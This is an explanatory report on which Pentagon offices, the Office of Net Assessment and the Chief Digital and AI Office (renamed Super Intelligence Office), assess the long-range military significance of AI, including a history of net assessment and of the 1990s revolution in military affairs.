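# Who in the Pentagon assesses the long-range military significance of AI: the Office of Net Assessment and the Chief Digital and AI Office

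## The two offices and the question they leave open

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment (ONA), founded in 1973, compared the long-term military prospects of the United States with those of its rivals. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which began work in 2022, brings data tools and artificial intelligence (AI) into everyday military use. Because the ONA studied military competition in general and the CDAO focuses on what AI can do now, it is unclear who, if anyone, is responsible for assessing the effect that far more capable AI would have on the balance between great powers.

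Both offices belong to a department with two names. Statutes call it the Department of Defense. President Trump's Executive Order 14347 of 5 September 2025 added "Department of War", which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* calls a secondary designation. Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that a formal change would require an act of Congress. Recent press releases use "Secretary of War" for the post that laws and older directives call "Secretary of Defense", which Pete Hegseth has held since January 2025.

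### What each office does

*The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, traces the ONA to an agreement between Henry Kissinger and James Schlesinger, then Secretary of Defense. Schlesinger wanted independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union, covering where the two sides stood, how the competition was changing, US advantages and disadvantages, and future problems and opportunities. Andrew Marshall, the first director, ran the office for more than four decades, until 2015. He provided written analysis to the secretary and a few other senior leaders, some of it by outside researchers under contract. An archived Pentagon page, *Director of Net Assessment*, shows that the job later widened from the Soviet Union to "other countries or groups of countries". In March 2025 Hegseth ordered the office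 closed and asked for a plan to rebuild it in a different form.

The CDAO serves many more people. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, announced it in late 2021, and it became fully operational on 1 June 2022. According to *Pentagon’s AI, data office fully operational as leadership posts filled* (Demarest, 2022), its purpose was to speed the adoption of AI and data analytics across the department, and it absorbed four existing units, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the data platform Advana. It provides commanders, intelligence staff and clerks with working software and the policies for using it. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources and supports command decisions. Another is GenAI.mil, which gives service members access to commercial AI models. Since 13 November 2026 the CDAO has been called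 the Super Intelligence Office (SIO), with its programs unchanged.

The ONA was much smaller than the CDAO. It had about a dozen staff and cost $10 million to $20 million a year, out of a defense budget of $850 billion, according to a New York Times report that ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025). The CDAO's chief technology officer directorate, which the CDAO has since abolished, had an allocation of more than $340 million for fiscal year 2024, according to MeriTalk's *DoD CDAO to Cut CTO Directorate in FY2026 Budget*. That is at least seventeen times the annual cost of the entire ONA.

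The offices' time horizons differ just as much. Marshall's analysts studied how a rivalry might stand decades later. In January 2026 Hegseth gave the CDAO 30 days to define "AI deployment velocity metrics" for the department's leading AI projects, with reports at least monthly after that, according to the War Department. Deployment speed is a reasonable thing for an office charged with adoption to measure, but a secretary can't use it to judge whether a rival's AI could undo an American advantage in ten or fifteen years.

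### From an analyst to the president

Suppose an analyst concludes that a technology ten years away will make some class of weapons obsolete. The conclusion will have no effect unless it reaches someone who can move money or forces. In a large department this is ordinarily slow, because the draft first goes to every office with a stake in the matter for comment. The offices that own the threatened weapons have the strongest reasons to object, and the version that reaches the top may leave out anything an office objected to.

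The ONA's charter at the time, the Department of Defense's *Director of Net Assessment* (2009), made its director a principal staff assistant, one of the senior officials who answer directly to the Secretary of Defense. A CNAS article reports that the office was also instructed to send its findings straight to the department's leaders, so that the bureaucracy could not block them or water them down. The article gives an example from the 1990s, when most of Washington expected China to settle into the existing international order, but the ONA's analysts concluded that China meant to build the means to overturn it. The article argues for keeping the office, so it naturally uses a case that turned out well. Mistaken conclusions would have reached the secretary just as quickly.

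The secretary can pass the belief on to the president. The secretary is by law the president's principal assistant on defense matters and sits on the National Security Council, where the president hears the arguments for and against a course of action. An assessment can change what the secretary argues there even if the president never sees it. Its qualifications can also be lost along the way, so that the president may hear "they are about to get it" instead of "perhaps one chance in five, if they solve these problems before we do", or may not hear about it at all.

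In 2022 the CDAO reported to the deputy secretary. Since August 2025 it has reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, which puts one more official between its head and the top of the department, although a defense official told MeriTalk, in *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*, that the change would add no layers of review. In October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* also lists the under secretary, Emil Michael, as a member, and describes the force's job as coordinating federal efforts in the field. Through him, what the SIO's staff believe about AI could reach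 the White House fairly quickly, but they are mostly in a position to know about systems that the armed forces already use or are about to buy.

This matters most when officials must decide before they know whether the technology works. If intelligence agencies reported that a rival state had a very large project to build a new kind of AI, the president could leave it alone, speed up American work, negotiate limits on both sides, or try to slow the rival down.

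There is some evidence that the Pentagon has prepared for the last of these, at least for weapons. Politico reported that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memorandum on 14 April 2026 creating a classified Technology Support Office. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Reportedly Created Secret Tech Sabotage Unit in April*, the office is to develop hacking tools, ways to interfere with supply chains, and deceptions that lead an adversary to install faulty parts, all to gain time. Other military and intelligence bodies would carry out the operations. One former official guessed that the linked contracts could exceed $1.5 billion. A Pentagon spokesman called the story "simply not true". Even if the story is right, it is unclear whether a rival's AI project would count as a target.

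A crude calculation shows how much hangs on the underlying belief. Let *p* be the president's probability that whoever first builds the new AI gains an advantage the other side cannot offset in time. Let *L* be the loss to the United States if the rival is the one who gains it, *d* the amount by which sabotage lowers the rival's chance of getting there first, and *C* the expected cost of the sabotage, including retaliation. Looking at these terms alone, sabotage is worth its cost only if

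*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*.

Because *L* could be enormous, modest changes in *p* can change the decision. If a president's estimate of *p* rises from 1 percent to 30 percent, the left-hand side grows thirtyfold, and an operation that looked reckless may begin to look prudent. Overestimating *p* could start a conflict over a technology that would have changed little, and the country could lose through inaction if the president underestimates it.

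The inequality leaves out the rival's own beliefs. Leaders in Beijing have their own value of *p*, and if it is high, they may act against an American project whether or not they are right. An assessor would have to estimate both how the technology will develop and what each side expects the technology to do.

### AGI, superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

The AI at issue in such a decision is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide range of domains. Definitions differ on whether AGI must do physical as well as intellectual work, and on whether it must match an ordinary adult or a leading specialist. Under a loose definition, AGI may be close, but its arrival need not change much militarily. Under a strict one, it may be further off, but a state that had it could in effect gain a very large number of expert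 engineers, planners and hackers. Officials who disagree about whether AGI would win a war may therefore be using different definitions.

Vincent notes that people in universities and industry typically use "artificial superintelligence", in lower case, to mean future systems that exceed human-level general intelligence. UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*, which relays a report by the trade publication Breaking Defense, gives much the same definition and adds that no such system exists.

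The capitalised term "Super Intelligence" has a different origin. It comes from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch, and it cannot change a statute. Hindustan Times printed the full text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. According to the order's opening statement of purpose, today's frontier systems far exceed what people had in view when the phrase "artificial intelligence" first came into use. Section 2 directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents. Agencies need not alter existing regulations, contracts or grants.

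Section 3 gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code, except where a law provides otherwise. That provision covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, according to the law firm Wiley's summary in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. It sets no minimum level of ability, so it covers a program that predicts which army trucks will need new brakes as well as a hypothetical true superintelligence. The Marine Corps told its personnel on 23 October that SI covers the same technologies as the statutory definition of AI and that the rules on security, privacy, acquisition and responsible use stay the same, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super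 Intelligence Office*.

The meaning could still change, because the order gives the president's science and technology assistant 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose legislation with a new definition. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that only Congress can change the statutory definition. The proposal must reflect the capabilities described in the order's first section, which are mainly those of present-day frontier systems. Such a definition might separate the best current models from ordinary software, but it would not single out machines that exceed human ability.

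The names "Super Intelligence Office" and "Super Intelligence Force" are therefore not evidence that anyone in either body studies superintelligence or AGI. To learn what they work on, one must examine their programs and assigned duties.

### Who can impose a duty

Congress imposes the strongest duties, and for the armed forces it mostly does so through the annual national defense authorization act (NDAA). The NDAA sets policy for the department and authorizes its programs up to stated amounts; separate appropriations acts supply the money. Congress has passed one every year since 1961, though many other bills fail, so members use it to create offices, demand reports and assign tasks. Each act is named for a fiscal year, which begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law in December 2025. Its section 1535 requires a group of senior officials called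 the AI Futures Steering Committee. The committee keeps "AI" in its name because the order on terminology does not change statutes.

A duty can also rest on a standing directive, which the department issues for itself and can rewrite. The ONA's charter was one such directive. The Department of Defense issued versions of it in 2001, 2009 and 2020. The 2020 version, *Director of Net Assessment*, cites a provision of the authorization act for fiscal year 2015 and the secretary's general powers. The weakest basis for a duty is a specific tasking, in which a senior official asks a named body for an answer and the duty ends when the body delivers it.

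Any of the three would count as a mandate, which here means a duty, assigned to a specific body, to answer a question. An analyst's private interest in AGI would not count, nor would a mission statement that promises superiority through AI. The question is whether any defense body has a duty to determine if AGI would be strategically decisive. AGI would be decisive if it gave its holder an advantage that a rival could not offset in time and that would settle a war or a long rivalry.

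## Net assessment: what it is and how it differs from a forecast

A net assessment compares how two or more rivals stand in a military competition and how their positions are changing. It covers each side's strengths, weaknesses and likely responses to the other. "Net" is used roughly as in accounting, for what remains after the analyst sets one side against the other. Andrew Marshall developed the idea in memoranda in the early 1970s, several of which Skypek (2010) quotes at length in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*. In *The Nature and Scope of Net Assessments*, which Skypek dates to April 1973, Marshall called a net assessment "a careful comparison of U.S. weapon systems, forces, and policies" with those of other countries. He wanted it to include doctrine, training, logistics, how well equipment would probably work in different environments, and how each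 side's design and buying habits affected its costs and delivery times.

Marshall had formed this view at RAND, the research organisation where he had worked since 1949. In 1966 he wrote that analysts can estimate a country's military power only in relation to another country or alliance. To show how counting can mislead, he cited Germany's quick defeat in 1940 of French and British forces about equal to its own in men and equipment. Someone who had counted only divisions and tanks would have expected a stalemate.

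### A slow start

The US government had tried something similar before. In 1953 President Eisenhower set up a small group, later named the Net Evaluation Subcommittee. Each year it worked out how a nuclear war with the Soviet Union might go, usually looking no more than two years ahead. After its report of January 1956, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that in such a war the United States would suffer almost total economic collapse and about 65 percent of the population would need medical care. The Johnson administration abolished the group at the request of Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who thought its studies duplicated other work.

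By the early 1970s President Nixon was unhappy with intelligence agencies' reporting on Soviet forces. He created a Net Assessment Group on the National Security Council staff in November 1971, and Marshall became its head. Marshall argued for a new approach in RAND's *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets* (1972), which urged the United States to work out what the extended arms race was about and clarify its own goals so that it could compete better.

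For more than a year the group made almost no progress. On 1 August 1972 it proposed a study of how efficient and effective the two military establishments were. Melvin Laird, then Secretary of Defense, objected to running the study through several departments and said there was no well-understood method for it. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, preferred to wait until after the presidential election. On 7 March 1973 Marshall gave Kissinger five options, the last of which was to give up, in a memorandum that accompanies Kissinger's *Program for National Net Assessment* (1973). Marshall favoured a modest first study with Laird's successor, Elliot Richardson. He expected little from another option, an interdepartmental group on how to do net assessment, which he described as "a ploy to get the major players materially involved". Three weeks later Kissinger ordered the creation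 of such a group and made Marshall its chair.

Admiral Thomas Moorer, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected to the group's report because he thought the concept was still ill-defined and that the Joint Chiefs, not civilians, should make military assessments. Nixon approved the program anyway, and the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 224* set up a standing committee to run it from the White House. This arrangement lasted only a few months. Marshall became director of net assessment at the Pentagon on 18 October 1973, under his old RAND colleague James Schlesinger, and in November the secretary of defense took over commissioning assessments. Some histories give an earlier date for the office because a Pentagon directive had created it on paper in December 1971.

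### The steps

No manual sets out a procedure for net assessment. Skypek, who interviewed current and former members of the Office of Net Assessment, describes what an assessor typically covers and says the order is a matter of taste.

The assessor first chooses a competition to study. It may be regional, such as the forces facing each other in Central Europe, or functional, such as nuclear weapons or control of the sea. The choice affects what is worth measuring. In a naval rivalry, the number of ships matters less if one side can't keep them at sea, so the assessor also looks at maintenance, crews and what the navy is for.

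The analyst next examines trends on both sides. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Net Assessment*, these typically run a decade or more into the past and as far into the future. Skypek gives the example of two imaginary neighbours, Green and Orange. Green spends ten years buying combat aircraft but can't afford precision munitions for them. Its economy then grows quickly, it buys the munitions, and it soon has a strike capability that Orange lacks. An analyst who looked at any single year's purchases could easily have missed the danger, because the aircraft weren't much of a threat until the munitions arrived.

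The assessor then looks for asymmetries, the areas where one side has a comparative advantage or does things differently. Orange may be weaker in the air and stronger on land and at sea, and each country will prepare for the war that suits it. Aims, doctrine and organisation matter as well as equipment. If Green changes its air doctrine from defending its territory to striking first, the balance shifts even though Green has bought no new aircraft.

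Perhaps the hardest part of a net assessment is judging how the rival sees the balance. Marshall argued in 1982 that Soviet planners probably assumed different scenarios and objectives from American ones and used different measures of effectiveness, so they could reach a different answer about the same forces. American nuclear doctrine at the time relied heavily on the ability to destroy the Soviet economy and society. In 1976 Marshall had noted that the Soviets were dispersing industry, storing grain and building hardened shelters for their leaders, which suggested that they didn't think about nuclear war in the same way. Deterrence depends on the opponent's estimate of the outcome, so an American calculation that the United States was safe would have offered little reassurance if Soviet leaders had concluded that they could survive a war.

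Finally, the assessor extends the trends into several plausible futures, some of them twenty to twenty-five years away. The assessor then tests these futures in war games and other exercises and identifies the problems and opportunities that emerge. Marshall reduced this to a few questions for a senior official: whether the country has a problem, how big it is, whether it is getting better or worse, and what is causing it.

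### Diagnosis without a prescription

Marshall wrote that net assessors should offer "diagnosis of problems and opportunities, rather than recommended actions". Gideon Akavia's Hebrew review *How to Formulate a Long-Term Strategy* explains that the office was to warn the secretary early enough for a decision to make a difference, while officers in the armed services, who would have to carry out any solution, were to propose it. Marshall and his staff also stayed out of dividing the yearly budget. Defence Connect, an Australian trade publication, reports that Marshall firmly opposed using net assessment to plan the size and make-up of forces.

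This restraint helps readers trust the assessment, because they will suspect an office with a program to promote of describing the problem to fit it. A dozen civilians telling the Navy what to buy would also have given people like Moorer a much stronger case for shutting them down. The same reasoning counts against asking an office that buys a technology to judge how much that technology matters.

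In practice, it was hard to keep assessment separate from recommendation. An analyst who tells a defense secretary that a rival overreacts to one kind of American weapon comes close to recommending that weapon. The office went further in its 2016 study of long wars, which pointed to a need for large munitions stockpiles, according to *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*, a Foreign Affairs article that the Hudson Institute republished.

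### Four neighbouring kinds of analysis

In principle, an intelligence estimate covers only the rival. In the 1970s contest between American bombers and Soviet air defenses, an intelligence officer would estimate how many interceptors and missiles the Soviets had, how well those weapons worked and what Soviet leaders meant to do with them.

The CIA's *What Role Should Intelligence Play in US-Soviet Net Assessments?* (1977) explains that some comparison was unavoidable, because a projection of Soviet forces means little to readers who don't know what those forces could do against American ones. The memorandum ranks the possible comparisons by ambition. The simplest is the range at which a Soviet missile could engage a B-52 bomber. A more demanding one pits the entire Soviet air defense system against a mixed American force of bombers and missiles. The broadest two cover the whole military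 balance, perhaps ten years ahead, and all military and non-military power. Admiral Stansfield Turner, the new Director of Central Intelligence, thought his analysts should do the two simpler kinds themselves and favored a national body for the broader ones, with intelligence taking part.

CIA analysts had tended to avoid exploring American options because doing so would have drawn them into making policy, and they sometimes lacked access to data on American forces. But the agency had written full net assessments of rivalries between other countries, including India and Pakistan, and North and South Korea. The limit was therefore mostly institutional, and a similar one probably exists today. An agency could know a great deal about a rival's AI program without being the right body to compare it with the American one. The memorandum also reports that the National Security Council had been without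 an active net assessment system for many years, so the national program Nixon approved in 1973 had evidently faded.

A systems analyst would approach the bombers from the American side, comparing the cost and effect of the available options. The analyst might ask whether bombers or missiles could destroy a given set of targets more cheaply. McNamara's Pentagon relied heavily on this method. It is sensible for choosing between two aircraft, but Marshall thought it incomplete because it reduced complicated problems to purely quantitative ones. It also tends to treat the enemy's defenses as fixed, when a new bomber may cause the enemy to build different ones.

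A technology forecaster would try to predict when a radar able to track low-flying bombers will exist and how good it will be. RAND's *Net Technical Assessment* proposes a method between forecasting and net assessment, in which analysts describe the state of the art in a chosen field, measure where each country stands and identify the most important military uses. In the 1970s, the Pentagon had an Office of Net Technical Assessment, which compared American and Soviet systems but did not assess the wider political and strategic contest. The Carter administration closed the office.

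The difference between a net assessment and a forecast matters most for AGI. Suppose someone correctly predicts that an American company will build it in 2032. The secretary of defense still wouldn't know how soon China could copy it, what China would do in the meantime, whether the armed forces could make use of it, or whether Chinese leaders would see it as a threat worth going to war over. A net assessment addresses those questions, but the assessor still needs the forecast. The Strategy Bridge recommends net assessment partly because it relies less than other methods on predicting future capabilities. That seems right for rivalries that depend on geography, budgets and military habits, which change slowly. The argument is much weaker for a technology with no military track record, because there are few past trends to extend and a ten-year error in the forecast could overturn the rest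 of the analysis.

In a war game, people act out one contest. A Blue team plays the United States, a Red team plays the adversary, and a Control team rules on the results. A game about the bombers might follow a single raid, and it might end differently with different players or a different starting crisis. Marshall's office used games often, mainly to test its hypotheses and to learn how each side might perceive the other. The Eisenhower group's reports had some of the same limits as war games. They described particular wars in alarming detail but covered too short a period to show the direction of a long rivalry.

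### What the Soviet Union spent on defense

The best-known example of the method concerns the Soviet defense burden, the share of Soviet national output spent on the military. This was close to the program's original subject, since the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 186* (1973) ordered a first national assessment of what it cost each side to produce, maintain and operate comparable forces. The first study compared ground forces.

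*The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*, whose author once worked for Marshall, gives this account of the dispute. The CIA believed that the Soviet economy was roughly half the size of the American one and that both countries spent about 6 percent of output on defense. Yet the Soviet Union was somehow maintaining and modernising a much larger military.

Some simple arithmetic shows why this was odd. Set American output at 100 and Soviet output at 50. Then

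American defense spending = 6% × 100 = 6

Soviet defense spending = 6% × 50 = 3.

On these figures, the Soviets were getting a bigger force for half the money. (This comparison does not account for differences in prices, which matter because a Soviet conscript cost far less than an American volunteer.) If the Soviets were that efficient, the outlook for the United States was bleak, because they could keep up the effort indefinitely and easily increase it.

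Marshall doubted that Soviet leaders were "miracle makers". His office concluded that the military was taking a far larger share of the economy than the CIA believed. According to the article, this work led the CIA to revise its estimate to between 16 and 18 percent. At 17 percent, Soviet spending in the example is 8.5, more than the American figure, so the large force needs no special explanation.

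The burden is military spending as a share of output, so an estimate of it can be too low because analysts missed some military spending or because they overestimated the economy. If military spending is 6 and output is 50, the burden is 12 percent. If output is actually 35, the burden is about 17 percent, even though the armed forces haven't changed. Someone whose job is to study weapons can easily overlook an error in the estimate of output.

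The revision changed the strategic advice more than the military count. In the example, if the United States raises defense spending by 1 percent of its output, the Soviet Union must spend another 2 percent of its own to match the increase. That would be hard for a country spending 6 percent of its output on defense, and much harder for one already spending 17 percent. Marshall's office concluded that the Soviets would find their effort difficult, perhaps impossible, to sustain, so time favored the United States and Washington had no need to negotiate as the weaker party.

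It also suggested choosing weapons partly for the costs they imposed on the other side. President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, in part because land- and sea-based missiles seemed to make it unnecessary. That was reasonable if one considered only American options. The ONA pointed out that the Soviets had more than 37,000 miles of border, feared air attack intensely and had a separate military service for air defense, on which they often spent more than on their nuclear forces. It argued that a new bomber would encourage them to keep spending on air defense. The Reagan administration revived the B-1 in 1981, partly because of this analysis, according to the article, and American analysts later calculated that the Soviets had spent about ten times as much on air defense as the United States had on bombers.

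That ratio doesn't show what the B-1 achieved, because the Soviets already had the world's most extensive air defense network and would have kept much of it running against older bombers. The relevant comparison is between the B-1's cost and the extra Soviet spending it caused, which the article doesn't estimate. The office's role in the decision is also open to question. Barry Watts, another former member of Marshall's staff, told Skypek that the office had its least influence under Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary.

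The article reports that Soviet economic data released after the Cold War put the burden even higher than the CIA's revised range, though it gives no number. If so, Marshall was right about the direction of the error. But he concluded that the Soviets couldn't sustain the burden and didn't say when it would become too much, and a secretary of defense would have wanted to know whether that was five years away or thirty. A heavy burden also doesn't prove that military spending brought down the Soviet Union.

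### Objections and replies

Laird complained in 1972 that nobody could say what the method was, and that complaint has never quite gone away. According to an obituary essay in Foreign Affairs (2019), many people simply defined net assessment as "what Andy Marshall does". Even sympathetic readers criticized early work. In declassified Department of Defense comments (1974) on a naval net assessment, the writer agrees with its message but calls its measures "still rather crude" and warns that any moderately informed critic could partly discredit them.

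Practitioners reply that a fixed method would be worse, because measures that suit tank armies don't suit submarines, and a standard checklist would lead analysts to count whatever was easiest to count. Marshall thought the most productive resource was "sustained hard intellectual effort". This is partly right, since good historians don't follow an algorithm either. But historians can check one another's sources, and a method that relies on judgment needs that kind of checking more than a mechanical one does.

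Marshall himself admitted that judgment was sometimes not enough. The National Interest's *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall*, which considers his record mixed and accuses him of hedging, quotes his foreword to a 1999 RAND volume on information warfare. After almost twenty years of studying changes in warfare, he wrote that "we certainly do not have adequate models" of the effects of information warfare. His admission is a warning for anyone who hopes to apply net assessment to AI, which also depends on software and can't be counted from a satellite photograph.

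Most of the office's assessments are highly classified because a frank comparison lists American weaknesses. This secrecy makes the office's work difficult to check. A review published by the U.S. Space Force of a volume of essays on net assessment says more historical examples of how to structure a diagnosis would have been welcome, and suggests that classification may have prevented this. The review points readers to declassified Cold War documents, and Skypek notes that much of the information an assessor needs is public. Outsiders can therefore attempt their own assessments, but they can't compare the office's successes with its failures, because most of the cases they know about come from people who admired it.

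Critics also worry that net assessment depended on one man, Andrew Marshall, for so long. Eliot Cohen, who served in the office as a military assistant in the 1980s, saw long tenure as an advantage because officers change jobs every two or three years, while studying a rivalry over decades requires someone who stays longer. Marshall also trained many people who went on to practise net assessment elsewhere, but they learned it largely by working with him because there were no textbooks. Divergent Options' *Assessing “Reflections on Net Assessment” by Andrew W. Marshall* recommends a later book of twelve interviews for relearning Cold War techniques. The Hudson Institute article defends the office against closure and warns that its tradition would be hard to re-establish once lost. That is a fair argument for keeping the office, but it also supports much of the critics' point, because a method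 that others could learn from the written record would be easier to rebuild.

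## Military revolutions: how the office recognised them and how well it did

Net assessments project trends into the future, but a military revolution can end those trends. In such a revolution, changes in technology, ways of fighting and organisation together make earlier methods obsolete. Andrew Krepinevich wrote the ONA's best-known study of such a change in 1992, as an army officer on Marshall's staff. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington research institute, published it in 2002 as *The Military-Technical Revolution*. Soon after the study was written, the office came to prefer the phrase "revolution in military affairs", because some readers took "military-technical" to mean that only technology mattered.

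Krepinevich identified four elements of a military revolution: a new technology, military systems that use it, new ways of operating with those systems, and changes in organisation that let forces carry out the new ideas. Together they must raise military effectiveness dramatically, perhaps tenfold or more, but the change need not be quick. The move from the trenches of the First World War to the armoured warfare of the Second took a generation, and nuclear weapons and their doctrine took ten to fifteen years.

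In 1940 France and Germany both had tanks, aircraft and radios. The French planned to use theirs to fight as they had in the First World War, but more effectively. The Germans combined them in a new kind of attack, in which armoured divisions with air support broke through the line and the slower infantry followed, and they won quickly. Britain had led the world in tanks in 1918. British writers such as J.F.C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart had described much of the new method before the Germans used it, but the British army never reorganised itself to fight that way.

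Krepinevich attributes the difference to each country's strategic situation and gives engineering little weight. Germany had lost a long war of attrition and needed a way to win quickly. The Treaty of Versailles had also taken away its tanks and aircraft, so its officers had no stock of old equipment to defend. Britain hoped not to send an army to the Continent at all.

Aircraft carriers followed a similar course, except that two rivals recognised their potential. The Royal Air Force controlled the aircraft on the Royal Navy's ships, and British officers valued carriers mainly for scouting and warning on behalf of battleships. American officers judged a carrier by how many flights it could launch. Japan saw the same potential, so neither it nor the United States gained the dominance at sea that Germany had on land from 1939 to 1942. Germany's advantage didn't last. By the end of the war the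 Allies had adopted its methods with far more tanks and aircraft, as a Lawfare review of one of Krepinevich's later books points out.

Such a change is hard to recognise before a war has demonstrated it. *Cavalry to Computer*, Krepinevich's 1994 article in The National Interest, notes that it took the Second World War to convince the major armies, including much of the German army, of what armoured warfare could do. Marshall's office was trying to reach such conclusions before a war.

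### From the Soviet general staff to the Pentagon

The idea came from Soviet theorists, who had been discussing a new military revolution since the mid-1970s, according to *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* (Watts, 2011). They expected it to come from precision munitions, wide-area sensors and computerised command. They had particular reason to worry because Soviet plans for a war in Europe relied on superior numbers and on sending forces forward in successive waves. American advances in finding and striking distant targets undercut both, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

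The Soviets called the combination of radar, computers and guided munitions a reconnaissance-strike complex. An airborne radar finds a column of tanks well behind the front, computers pass its position to a missile unit, and the missiles scatter guided munitions over the column before it can move away. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, said in 1984 that such developments could make conventional weapons at least ten times as destructive and bring their effects closer to those of weapons of mass destruction. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signs of a Revolution* credits him with coining the term "revolution in military affairs" in 1982.

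The Americans were building the technology while the Soviets did most of the thinking about where it would lead. Marshall's office noticed the Soviet writings in the mid-to-late 1970s and at first concluded that, since these weapons worried the Soviets so much, the United States should invest in more of them to worry the Soviets further. In the mid-1980s, Marshall turned to the question of whether the Soviets were right, when he and the economist Charles Wolf led a working group that looked twenty years ahead for a commission on long-term strategy. The group told planners to watch three developments, including major change in warfare. By 1987, Watts reports, Marshall had concluded that the Soviets were right.

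The 1992 assessment grew out of conversations during the Gulf crisis. On 24 January 1991, a week into the air campaign against Iraq, Marshall and Krepinevich discussed how they would recognise a new blitzkrieg. The work formally began that August and took about a year. Most of the office's assessments came from one person or a small group and relied on classified material. For this one, Marshall and Krepinevich held many expert panels and used very little classified material, because the subject was the future. Marshall hoped the participants would come away with a shared vocabulary.

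The panels seemed to agree that a period of major change had begun. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear, because Marshall had held the same view for several years and his office convened the discussions. He was more careful in writing, and said in a May 1994 memorandum, published as *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011), that the revolution "remains a hypothesis or conjecture", though a plausible one.

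### What the assessment claimed

Krepinevich thought three technologies were driving the change: much faster ways to gather and move information, conventional weapons that could hit distant targets accurately, and computer simulations for training and trying out new ideas. He expected the largest gains to come from connecting sensors to weapons. A missile that can hit anything within 500 kilometres is of little use unless its crew can find out where the target is before the target moves.

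Krepinevich expected war to become a contest between "hiders" and "finders". If the finders did well enough, they could attack an enemy's most important targets all at once, without first defeating its army. Two equal opponents would each depend on a network that might fail suddenly under attack, so each would have a reason to strike first. He feared that both might keep their forces on hair-trigger alert.

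He also expected tanks, manned aircraft, large warships, and big, unprotected satellites to become less central, but not to disappear. Tanks, for example, would still have to take and hold ground after long-range weapons had done most of the destruction.

Krepinevich compared the United States' progress in the military revolution to the early 1920s, with perhaps another ten or twenty years of change to come. He likened the Gulf War to the Battle of Cambrai in 1917, when massed British tanks broke through the German line but could not hold the ground. In 1991 the Americans had needed almost six months to connect their systems and had still achieved only a fraction of what those systems could do together.

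Although the assessment described a military revolution, it called for no major change in defense policy in the near term. The cover memorandum to Krepinevich's declassified 1992 original urges its recipient to read the closing section on four management questions: how to identify the right innovations, how to encourage the officers who pursue them, how to buy small numbers of new weapons for experiments, and what allies should do. Marshall repeated the priority in August 1993. Lawrence (2025), in *Some Thoughts on Military Revolutions*, quotes him as saying that the most important task for the next few years was to search more actively for insights into changes in doctrine, concepts and organisation.

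### How the claims fared

Watts wrote the most detailed public review of the record. He was not a neutral judge, since he had served two tours in the ONA and wrote while Marshall was encouraging analysts to return to the subject. Even so, his review contains a good deal that counts against the office's expectations.

The claim about precision weapons held up best. In the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, American and allied aircraft used more than 230,000 munitions, about 8 percent of them guided. In the 2003 campaign the total was under 28,000, about 65 percent of them guided. In absolute numbers, that gives roughly

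1991: 8% × 230,000 = 18,400 guided munitions

2003: 65% × 28,000 = 18,200 guided munitions.

The number of guided weapons hardly changed, while the number of unguided ones fell from about 212,000 to about 10,000. The two campaigns had different targets and aims, so the fall doesn't prove that precision made 200,000 bombs unnecessary. But it is consistent with a Defense Science Board estimate, made after the 1991 war, that guided munitions were twelve to twenty times as effective for each target destroyed. Ogarkov's "order of magnitude" was about right for individual weapons, though not necessarily for whole armies.

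Krepinevich was also right that armed forces would come to depend on commercial technology. During the 2003 invasion, commercial satellite links provided more than three-quarters of the communications capacity of the American air operations centre in Saudi Arabia. Opponents could also buy commercial technology. In 2009 Iranian-backed militants in Iraq captured unprotected video from American drones with software that cost as little as $25.95.

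Krepinevich's description of a future enemy proved partly accurate. He imagined a "streetfighter" state that would avoid open battle, place its forces among civilians and appeal to world opinion. If American troops occupied the country, it would wear them down with insurgency and terrorism. Much of this resembles what the United States later met in Iraq and Afghanistan. However, he overestimated the enemy's equipment. He gave his streetfighter nuclear weapons, cruise missiles and access to satellites, and the insurgents had nothing of the kind.

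Other changes came later than expected. CSBA's *Precision Strike* says that many observers in the early 1990s presumed other countries would quickly acquire precision weapons, since states tend to copy successful armed forces. The ONA's war games generally gave long-range strike systems to both sides. Yet by the early 2000s the United States was still the only country that could carry out long-range precision strikes around the world. When the Lebanese group Hezbollah fired about 4,000 rockets into Israel in 2006, nearly all of them were unguided.

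The predicted decline of tanks had not happened by the time Watts wrote. In 1996 the Marine Corps tested part of the idea in an exercise called Hunter Warrior, in which small teams called in long-range fire against a mechanised force. The teams destroyed 300 vehicles, but the mechanised force still achieved most of its objectives, including capturing a port and an airfield. In 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates recommended cancelling a family of lighter army vehicles, partly because fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan made him doubt that better information could make up for thinner armour.

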